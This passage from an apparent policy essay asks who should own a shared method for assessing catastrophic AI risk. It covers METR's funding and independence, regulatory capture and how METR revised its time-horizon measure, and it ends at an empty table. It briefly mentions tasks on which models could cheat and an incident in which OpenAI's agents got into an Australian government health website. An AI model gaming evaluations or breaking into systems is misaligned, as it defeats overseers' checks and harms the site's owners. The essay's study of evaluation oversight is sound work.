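METR gets most of its money from donations. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026). That is about seven times CAISI's annual budget, although donors may spread their commitments over several years. METR refuses money from the AI companies whose models it evaluates and from their employees. But it accepts free access to models and large amounts of free usage, and it could not do much of its testing without them.

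Some other evaluators have closer financial ties to developers. When the Future of Life Institute asked about outside testers, OpenAI named only METR and the American and British institutes as having no financial ties to it. The list did not include Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, which also tested its models. Google DeepMind said that it pays evaluators for their time and that payment never depends on their conclusions. Even under that sensible rule, an evaluator might soften a report in the hope of another contract.

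METR's donors have also attracted criticism. Infobae lists Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts among them, along with groups linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risk. In September the Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed that some of this money could be traced to Anthropic shares.

According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Bass argued that shares Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave away help fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, two philanthropic organizations that support METR. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and do not benefit him personally. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organization. Protos had not verified Bass's claim.

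The replies are more convincing against a charge of personal profit than against one about incentives. A foundation that holds Anthropic shares has more to give away when the price rises, so it has some interest in the company's success. But that interest would not show that the money reached METR or changed a finding. METR could settle part of the argument by asking its large donors to disclose their stakes in the companies it evaluates.

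The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, published a letter urging developers to use evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes the broader complaint that many of the Forum's members belong to one network of donors, boards and former colleagues. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to another research group, Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics.

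Some of this overlap is unavoidable in a small field. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. Shared donors may be a bigger problem for a custodian. If several groups with the same donors endorsed a counting rule, the public might mistake one network's opinion for broad agreement.

### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic gave METR much closer access than outside evaluators usually get. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting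 firm Accenture.

METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, METR may say publicly that Anthropic removed too much, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. The six METR evaluators working at Anthropic may not share their work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

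These terms are better than those OpenAI described to the Future of Life Institute, which require evaluators to get approval before publishing pre-release results. Google DeepMind publishes its own summaries of outside tests and has the final say over them. The blogger thezvi doubts that evaluators get everything an employee would see, since developers want to protect their intellectual property.

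In September, before Anthropic announced the details, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client's employees might have to withdraw from the audit.

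Anthropic's conditions cover money and shares but not friendships. METR deserves credit for disclosing those, and it could go further by keeping people with close personal ties off the relevant assessments. Finding more staff would be harder. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR had chosen not to test GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked capacity and partly because it was prioritizing a longer assessment of OpenAI. SE Gyges seems to be right about authority. Anthropic might damage its reputation by ending the arrangement, but METR has no legal power to stay.

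### What researchers could do as custodian

The strongest reason to choose researchers is that they can publish conclusions developers dislike. A joint industry body would probably not have given its best member 34%, or failed three well-known companies. Researchers also tend to publish enough detail for others to criticize their methods. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's time-horizon tasks are unrealistic because they can be scored automatically, mistakes rarely carry a penalty and no other AI agents interfere. He also argues that the human times came from too small and biased a group. METR had already acknowledged the problems with the tasks, and it revised the measure in 2026. CAISI's methods are largely unpublished, so they would be much harder to criticize in this way.

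Funding is a more serious weakness. The method's owner must be able to interpret it and protect its secret tests for years after the first donors stop giving. A university could house the work permanently, but its researchers would probably need grants too. Long commitments from several unrelated donors would offer more security, provided that no donor could withdraw its money over a ruling.

Even a well-funded research group would struggle to justify deciding how everyone measures catastrophic risk. Voters did not choose METR or SaferAI, and no legislature has asked either to own a method. Such a group could publish its reasons and invite objections, which would help people judge its work but would not give it a public mandate.

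Independent researchers also could not make a developer take part. Four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index did not answer its survey, including all three that received failing grades. One of those three, xAI, had answered for every previous edition.

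## How can a method be captured, and what protects it?

Each of the four possible custodians depends on investors, experts' employers, politicians or donors. Since the 1950s, scholars have studied how such dependence skews rules, but they still disagree about how often this happens and what would prove it.

### From Stigler to a standard of proof

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. A government can compel people, which no company can, so industries try to use that power. They may seek subsidies, barriers against new competitors, limits on substitute products or fixed prices. Voters might object, but following every decision would take each of them too much time, so they leave the decisions to representatives.

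Stigler tested the idea on truck weight limits. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where the roads were good, and where railroads mostly carried freight long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limit for four-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana protected the railroads more openly, allowing a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

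Readers now closely associate Stigler's article with "regulatory capture", but it never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. An appraisal in ProMarket finds much to value in the article but criticizes its phrase "as a rule" as an overstatement.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object to inferring a regulation's purpose from its effects. Almost any rule makes somebody better off, so the existence of winners doesn't show that the rule was written for them. They are also wary of treating colourful documents as proof of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission it had created would come to see things as the railroads did. The letter shows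 only that one observer with a stake in the outcome expected capture, though scholars have often quoted it as evidence that capture happened.

In Carpenter and Moss's definition, an industry captures regulation when its own deliberate action repeatedly turns the rules away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges this should:

1. set out a view of the public interest that others could dispute
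2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry
3. show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

If a custodian lowered its estimate of how often attackers succeed, for example, a critic alleging capture would have to argue that the old figure had better support, show that the change helped developers, and find that a developer had proposed or lobbied for it. The last step would be much easier if the custodian recorded who proposed each change. The same record could also clear a developer who was falsely accused.

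Carpenter and Moss accept that their demanding test may miss some real cases. That is sensible when the test is used to accuse someone, but a custodian writing its own rules needs to guard against more than deliberate misconduct, because a series of lenient assumptions would distort a risk estimate even if nobody planned it.

Moss and Carpenter also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be without the regulation, from weak capture, which reduces the regulation's benefit but leaves some. They suspect that strong capture is far less common. Evidence that developers had gained some undue influence over a shared method would therefore be a reason to repair it, and a reason to abandon it only if the capture was severe. They also describe "corrosive capture", in which an industry weakens rules to save itself money, whereas Stigler was mostly concerned with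 rules that kept competitors out. A shared method could be captured in both ways, with risk estimates that were too low and tests that only large companies could afford.

Büthe and Mattli (2011) studied who wins when companies from different countries disagree in three private standards bodies: ISO, IEC and the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes rules for company accounts. They surveyed more than 2,000 firms and conducted over 200 interviews, according to their own summary in The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011). A country's economic power mattered less than whether its companies learned of proposals early and took a common position. European interests tended to prevail in product standards and American interests in finance, because each side was better organized at home in the field where it prevailed.

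Three frontier developers that meet regularly would have both advantages over universities and charities scattered across many countries. If the developers' proposal were adopted, that alone would not mean they had captured the method, since their proposal might also be the best one.

### When is it right to rely on developers?

Policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the companies that have it, but *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that these companies have a stake in the outcome. A custodian of the method would have the same problem with developers.

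The custodian can at least ask for claims that others can check. A developer might say that a hacking test underrates its model because the testers used an outdated tool. That would justify changing the method, since anyone with access to the model could repeat the test with a newer tool. If the developer also said that its safeguards stop 40% of misuse but refused to share the data, the custodian would have to take its word, so that claim would not justify a change even if it were true.

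A custodian's record of decisions can also help outsiders detect capture. If nearly every change the custodian accepted from developers lowered the estimated risk, outsiders would have reason to investigate, though they might find that the original method had been too cautious.

### Where a risk method can bend

Companies can influence the choice of scenarios before any vote. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who spent years in standards work, says in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) that drafting often starts with an open call for contributions, so companies that already have an internal policy can shape the discussion from the start. A developer that submitted its own threat models as a first draft would influence which attackers and harms everyone else discussed, and scenarios missing from the draft could be left out without a vote.

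The definitions used in a method can decide its verdict, as can its counting rules. An expert who worked on both the international and European AI standards told the Observatory that ISO's broad definition of risk would have let companies balance profit against human rights. The expert said nobody had challenged the definition internationally until the European committee had to use it in support of a law.

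Default parameters are the figures assessors use when they lack better evidence, and small changes to them are easy to defend. In another invented example, a model without safeguards would add 0.3 successful attacks a year, and the risk tolerance is 0.2. If the method assumes that safeguards stop 30% of misuse, the estimate is 0.21 and the model fails. If it assumes 40%, the estimate is 0.18 and the model passes. Few experts could say confidently whether 30% or 40% was right. The custodian could also leave safeguards out of the calculation and bring the estimate down to about 0.18 by cutting three other figures by 15% each: the number of attackers, the share who would use the model and the help it gives them.

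Test data gives an advantage to whoever writes or supplies it. An employee who helped write secret test questions would know which skills they covered, even after handing over every copy. Developers may also hold the only records of attempted misuse, and could share the reassuring ones first.

A custodian's staff may hope to work for the companies they assess. Karpf reports seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and predicts that an embedded evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for one. Staff can also come to think like the industry. Carpenter and Moss's book calls this cultural capture, though by their definition it counts only if companies set out to cause it.

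Funding can influence a custodian, just as it can influence a paid evaluator, even if the funder makes no explicit threat. Free computing power and early access to models give developers similar leverage.

A group that controls the revision timetable can keep an old rule without defending it. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the European committee's dispute over whether to use ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard delayed that work by more than a year. Some of the Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies wanted the delay. Delaying updates to a frontier risk method would especially help a developer whose models had outgrown the current tests.

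### Who else could capture it?

Stigler's theory covered industries and any "other group of like-minded people". Carpenter and Moss add that unions or activists may value goods such as safety more highly than the public does. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that education, health care, finance, law and the media, whose economic interests AI may threaten, could try to sway a central regulator. Any of these groups might favour scenarios that make AI look more dangerous.

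A government could protect its own country's developers by choosing defaults that favor them. It could do so secretly if the defaults came from classified intelligence. Donors could bias the method by paying for detailed work on the risks that concern them most, leaving other scenarios with old data and rough guesses.

Evaluators also have their own interests. Stigler expected every occupation with enough political power to try to control entry. If established verifiers advised the custodian on whom to approve, they could demand credentials that few newcomers had. A more complicated method would also bring them more paid work. Even without a financial motive, people who trained together and read the same research may share a mistaken assumption that none of them questions.

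### What studies of AI have found

No shared method exists to study, so the evidence on AI so far concerns policy and standards in general. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about industry influence in the United States. The experts were most concerned that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. These are mostly outcomes of corrosive capture.

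| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Capture of academics | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Capture of the media | 7 |

The counts show which channels experts recognized, but a channel that came up in 15 interviews isn't necessarily twice as powerful as one that came up in seven. The interviews also don't measure how much any policy changed. Still, experts mentioned agenda-setting often, which suggests that a custodian should pay as much attention to who proposes scenarios as to who votes on them.

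For *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues instead searched news coverage for signs of industry influence. They found 27 established patterns of corporate capture in articles about major AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News reports record public arguments well but will miss a quiet change to a technical annex, which is the most likely way for someone to weaken a risk method.

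Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors business lobbying in the EU, tried to find out who belonged to JTC 21, the CEN and CENELEC committee writing standards for the AI Act. The committee publishes no membership list, so researchers searched LinkedIn for people who said they took part or whom others described as taking part. They found 143 people, including a few from other online sources.

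| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55% of the sample. The Observatory sees no reason to assume that self-reporting biased the sample, but consultants who sell advice on the AI Act have more reason than civil servants to advertise their membership. The Observatory also could not confirm every person's claim. The committee was larger than the sample. Its November 2025 plenary had about 200 registered participants from 22 European countries, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

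In February 2026 the European Commission gave a conflicting figure, citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. But in January 2025 the Commission had told the Observatory that industry was still the majority. The membership may have changed between the two counts, or they may have classified people differently. A self-employed consultant, for example, could count as an independent in one and a consultancy in the other. Outsiders can't easily check because the questionnaire results are on a platform they can't access.

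Members of the national committees, which decide how each country votes, are easier to count because some committees publish their names. Industry held 30 of the 52 places on the Dutch committee and more than half the places on the French and British ones. Two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society.

Attendance still doesn't prove influence. A member of one national committee estimated that about 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, but delegation leaders must present the position agreed by their national committee.

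The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is better evidence because its outcome is known. One participant said large technology companies pushed hard to use that standard for quality management. Other experts resisted, the Commission judged the standard unsuitable for the AI Act, and the committee wrote EN 18286 instead. Despite their numbers, the companies did not get the text they reportedly wanted, although they may have benefited from the delay.

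### Votes on a 12-seat board

Voting rules can give a minority more power than its share of seats suggests. Suppose a custodian's board has 12 seats, five of them for developers. If changes need a two-thirds majority, or eight votes, the seven other members cannot pass one alone, so the developers can block any tightening of the method by voting together. If changes need only a simple majority, or seven votes, the other members can pass one without the developers if they all agree.

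A simple majority also makes the method easier to weaken, because the five developers then need only two allies. The table shows how both effects change if developers have fewer seats.

| Developer seats | Can the others tighten alone with 8 votes? | Can they with 7 votes? | Allies developers need to loosen with 8 votes | Allies they need with 7 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | Yes, if all agree | 3 | 2 |
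| 4 | Yes, if all agree | Yes, with one vote to spare | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | Yes, with one vote to spare | Yes, with two to spare | 5 | 4 |

The board could require seven votes to tighten the method and eight to loosen it. Someone would then have to classify each change, which is hard when a revision raises the risk estimate for cyber attacks and lowers it for biological weapons. The board could recalculate past assessments with the revised method and treat the revision as loosening if it lowers any of their risk estimates. This would make it harder for the board to correct a rule that was too strict.

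### Testing the protections

A compulsory levy would prevent developers from punishing the custodian by withdrawing money. If three companies instead funded it voluntarily with $10 million each, any one of them could cut its budget by a third by leaving. Under a levy, developers would still control access to their models, and the legislators who set the levy would gain some of the leverage the companies had lost. A formula fixed for several years would limit the legislators' leverage.

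Levy money could also help others take part. The EU already gives the consumer group ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000 for their work on all kinds of standards. Neither has a vote in the European committee, so the money helps them argue their case but doesn't let them block a decision.

Limits on seats can remove a developer veto, as the table shows, but only if the custodian knows whom each member represents. Multinationals can join several national standards bodies, and the Observatory's sources suggested that some pay consultants to speak for them elsewhere. One expert recalled hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realizing that they all had the same line manager. A limit should therefore cover a company's subsidiaries and paid consultants. It still wouldn't stop the company from influencing a draft before the board saw it.

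Conflict-of-interest rules deal with staffing more directly. Members of the Commission's expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission opposes applying this rule to JTC 21 because it would exclude the companies that make AI systems and lose their expertise. That is a good argument against a complete ban, but a custodian could let developers' employees give evidence and require them to leave before the vote. It could also require consultants to name their clients, which would exclude nobody. A waiting period before staff could join a developer would make the prospect of a job there less tempting, but it would also make recruitment harder. None of these rules would change what people sincerely believe after years in the industry.

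Publishing dissents would make it harder to quietly change defaults and interpretations. A board member who thought 40% was too generous a figure for safeguards could explain why, and later researchers would have some of the evidence Carpenter and Moss ask for. But dissents would not reveal a scenario that never reached the board unless members could also publish proposals the chair refused to discuss.

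European standards work is far less open. The code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about each other, and the public cannot see the committee's agendas or minutes. In April 2026, Teresa Anjinho noted in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the 2024 court ruling on access to finished standards did not settle whether these documents should also be public.

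Outside replication is the best check on calculations. A second team could apply the counting rule to the same inputs and vary the defaults to see whether the verdict changed. In the safeguards example, it would find that the model passes only if safeguards stop at least a third of misuse, so readers would know which assumption to question. A team that wrote its own test questions could also check whether the official questions were unusually easy. But replicators who accept the same scenarios will miss the same risks, particularly if they share donors or training with the custodian. A developer can also refuse them access to the model.

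A right of appeal lets someone overturn a biased interpretation. Under EU law, member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard after it has been cited, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A custodian should let outsiders as well as developers appeal. If only developers could, staff would soon learn that only strict rulings caused them trouble.

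Appeals give opponents another way to delay a revision. Stigler cited a finding that gas sold between American states cost 5 to 6% more than gas sold within a single state, because of the administrative costs of federal reviews, including delay. The custodian could apply a new rule during an appeal, and suspend the rule only if the appellant showed that it would cause serious harm.

According to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, Karen Yeung and a colleague named Shaw want to take politically contested digital standards away from the standards bodies and have the Commission preside over them through "common specifications". In February the Commission had no plans to write any for AI, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. A credible threat to write them would give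 companies less to gain from delay, but if the Commission did so, officials would control the text and could face political pressure themselves.

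## How quickly must the method change, and who can change it in time?

Developers can exploit a custodian that revises its method slowly. But if a custodian could rewrite any part of the method at a week's notice, a developer with influence over the custodian could weaken the method just as quickly. The right speed depends on which part of the method is changing.

### Four kinds of change

Correcting an error means making the calculation match the method's existing text. If a formula counts the same attack twice, every assessment that uses it is wrong, so the custodian should fix it within days. Its staff can do so without a vote because nobody is choosing a new rule. Someone might present a new rule as a correction, so staff could guard against this by quoting the sentence in the method that the old calculation violated.

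Replacing a test that models have mastered is nearly as urgent. Once every leading model answers everything correctly, a developer can truthfully report that its new model scored no higher than the last one, even if the new model is much more dangerous. Staff can write replacements in advance and keep them secret. But they need a few weeks to try each one on existing models, because a harder test can change the verdict on a model that hasn't changed. If a model scores 65% on the old test and 50% on the new one, it no longer reaches a 60% trigger, and the custodian has loosened the threshold without announcing it.

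A method needs to cover new risk pathways quickly, in rough form, and add estimates of their risk later. A method whose cyber scenarios all began with a human attacker, for example, might have had no place for the incident in which OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website. Within weeks, a custodian could ask developers to test for that behaviour and describe the results in words. Experts would need longer to agree on how often it might cause serious harm, and on how to avoid counting the same attack under both cyber crime and loss of control.

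A change to a threshold deserves the most deliberation because it changes how much risk people must accept, even if the models stay the same. The custodian can supply evidence, but whoever sets the risk tolerance should make the decision. A proposal to raise a threshold just as a model is about to cross it might be correct, but it would need much better evidence than the same proposal made two years earlier.

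### How fast a test goes out of date

If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 in three months, 8 in a year and 512 in three years. If today's models could do one-hour tasks, models a year from now would be able to do a full day's work, and models three years from now about 13 weeks' work.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. In May 2026 METR warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks this measure, that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The models in the example would pass that limit after 16 months. The doubling time is also uncertain. In January METR put it at 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At those rates, task length would grow about 48-fold, 330-fold or 5,000-fold over three years.

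The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such trends greatly overstate what models can do in real research, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can score. He reports that on OpenAI's internal work, the length of task that models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If he is right, dangerous abilities may arrive later than the trends suggest. But most tests in a shared method would probably also be tidy tasks that a computer can score, so they would still go out of date at the faster pace.

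The pace of AI progress can change. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at very roughly twice the earlier rate, mostly because of help from AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. A custodian that fixed its review dates in 2025 could have found them too far apart by the end of 2026. It would be safer to start a review on a set date or when any model passes, say, 80% of a test's tasks, whichever comes first.

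### How METR revised its time horizon

METR's time horizon shows what revision involves in practice. A model with a two-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take people two hours. People often misread this as the model being able to work alone for two hours, and METR (2026) tried to correct them in a January note on the measure's limitations. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

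To calculate the horizon, METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate. The model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, roughly what METR's results imply for Claude Opus 4.6, the model would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 70 minutes or less.

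By late 2025, only 14 of METR's 170 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, too few to tell how far the best models' abilities extended. The upper limit of its range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate. METR (2026) released a new version, Time Horizon 1.1, on 29 January. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total to 228 and the number of long tasks to 31. Most of the removals and changes were made to address confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks on which a model could cheat. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell to 2.3 times the central estimate.

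METR then scored some older models again.

| Model | Horizon under version 1.0 (minutes) | Under version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

None of these models had changed, but the estimates for the oldest ones fell and those for the newer ones rose, so progress since 2023 now looked faster, with a doubling time of 131 days instead of 165. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for choosing them. If a shared method had set a threshold at three hours, GPT-5 would have crossed it in January because METR had changed the tasks, so whoever chose the tasks would in effect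 have moved the threshold.

When METR changed its tasks, it also switched its testing software from its own program to the British institute's Inspect, which could have altered the scores too. To separate the two effects, it ran five models on the old tasks and three on the new tasks, using both programs each time. On the new tasks, o3 scored 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with Inspect. Most of the shift therefore came from the tasks, although o3 and GPT-4o had done somewhat better on the old tasks with the old software.

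Comparisons between versions still need care. METR rescored only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available and others were too weak to affect the trend. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, has only its old figure of 114 minutes. GPT-5's horizon was 1.2 times as long as Opus 4.1's under the old version, but it looks almost twice as long if a reader compares GPT-5's new figure with Opus 4.1's old one. METR keeps both sets of results on its tracking page and publishes its data and code, so a careful reader can avoid this mistake.

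### The March correction

METR then found an error in its curve-fitting. The software penalized steep curves, a common technique called regularization, which made every curve slightly too flat. The effect was greatest for the strongest models, because METR had few long tasks to show where their success rates fell to 50%, and a flatter curve reaches that point at a longer task length. METR fixed the problem on 3 March, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. On 20 March, METR (2026) explained the error in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*.

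METR also tried other reasonable curves, some of which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. It described them as alternatives rather than corrections, a sensible distinction that can be hard to draw. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. This happened because the curve no longer had to flatten to allow for a few surprising failures on easy tasks. Under a shared method, a developer could make a respectable technical case for whichever curve kept its model below the threshold.

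The choice of tasks mattered even more. About 15% of METR's tasks were public, and without them Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to just over seven hours. The drop came almost entirely from its high scores on a few research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just good at that kind of work. So even without cheating, a few tasks could determine whether a model crossed a threshold.

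### A new suite that lasted three months

In its February progress report, METR (2026) called even the enlarged suite nearly saturated. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the range around Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate as 5 to 66 hours, so a custodian could not have said with confidence whether the model was above or below a threshold of one working day. The 16-hour warning followed on 8 May, just over three months after the suite's release.

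METR published its next major update on 20 November. If task length doubled every four months, it would have tripled between the warning and the update. METR has no committee of countries to consult, but it still needed more than six months, probably because long tasks are slow to build and check. A person working full time would need two and a half weeks to do a 100-hour task once, and some people fail. Even in January, METR had human times for only five of its 31 long tasks. So to revise its tests quickly, a custodian would need enough money to keep writing harder ones before models could pass the old ones.

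The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also broadened what METR measures. It added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these make the measure more relevant to whether AI can automate research, but they depend on human graders, who may disagree. A custodian that added them to a shared method would need to review them separately, as a new kind of measurement rather than just a harder version of the old tests.

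Nine days later an outside analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), checked part of METR's work in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual models' horizons were much less stable, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. The owner of a shared method could therefore be more confident using the trend to plan reviews than using one model's horizon to approve a release.

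### How Anthropic revised a promise

Unlike METR, which changed a measurement, Anthropic withdrew a promise when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge in earlier versions to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

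Anthropic mainly argued that if one careful company paused, the world could become less safe, because developers with weaker protections would carry on and set the pace. It also said that the science of evaluation was too immature to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, that the US government had shown little interest in regulation, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It offered more disclosure in place of the pledge, through published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

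These reasons are serious, since a pause that merely handed the lead to a reckless rival would be hard to defend. But an exception for close competition removes much of the promise's value, because competitors are most likely to be close behind when a developer has the most to lose by pausing. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME that he understood the change but worried that, without firm thresholds, danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm.

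Anthropic's board had to approve the change, but regulators, rivals and others who had relied on the pledge did not have to agree to it. A shared method would make such a retreat harder, because no developer could rewrite it alone. Developers could still agree to loosen a threshold that had become inconvenient for all of them.

The blogger Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from METR's November report and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. If a shared method used the same threshold, Anthropic would have an immediate interest in how the custodian defined "dramatic". One safeguard would be to apply any looser definition only to models whose training began after the custodian adopted it.

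### Tools for controlling change

Readers can use a version number to identify the rules behind a result only if every change to the rules gets a new number. METR's March correction changed its published figures but not the label, so results from before and after 3 March can both be called Time Horizon 1.1. A shared method could use three-part numbers. A change from 2.1.3 to 2.1.4 would be a correction, 2.2.0 would add new tests or scenarios, and 3.0.0 would change a threshold or the counting rule. Staff might be tempted to label a major change as minor to avoid a vote. To discourage this, the custodian could score a fixed set of past models under each revision and treat the revision as major if any model's verdict changes.

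Regular reviews make it harder to postpone an awkward revision, and banks already recalibrate their shared margin model on a schedule. For a frontier method, the custodian could review tests every quarter, scenarios every six months and the counting rule once a year. The quarterly review is meant to make someone explain in public why a test that every model passes is still in use, whether or not the review leads to a change.

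Some problems cannot wait three months. If a model found a new way to attack power stations, the custodian's staff could issue an emergency amendment requiring every developer to test for it. The amendment would expire after, say, 120 days unless the board confirmed it, so a rule that a few people wrote in a hurry could not become permanent by default. A developer might try to stall the board until the amendment expired, so the custodian could require a recorded vote before then. The custodian could also allow emergency amendments only to tighten the method, and leave any loosening to the ordinary procedure.

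Retesting older models is the best way to connect old and new results, but METR's experience shows that some will be unavailable. A custodian could ask each developer to preserve a few reference models, with the tools and settings that testers used. Saved records of the models' attempts would cost less to keep. The custodian could use them to recalculate results after correcting a scoring rule, but would still need to run the models on any new tasks.

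Developers also need to know which version applies to a model they are already assessing. The custodian could give them 60 days to finish under the old version if they report results under both versions where possible. A deadline based on the model's release date would be harder to exploit than one based on when the assessment began, because a developer could start an assessment early to avoid a stricter test. No grace period should apply when a revision fixes an error that made dangerous models look safe.

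The custodian should publish the reason for every change, the evidence behind it and its effect on past results. The evidence may be the hardest to publish. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic preparing the November report, and the company then redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said it was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research, according to Mother Jones. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean outsiders cannot tell whether the conclusions are sound. A custodian that had to tighten a threshold based on such evidence could let a few experts from outside the company read the full report and publish their votes, though other developers would still have to trust the experts' judgment.

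### How often the four candidates revise their work

None of the four candidates has revised a shared method for assessing catastrophic risk, so the table uses the closest record for each. The last column applies the four-month doubling time from the earlier illustration.

| Candidate | Closest record | Interval | Growth in task length over that interval |
|---|---|---|---|
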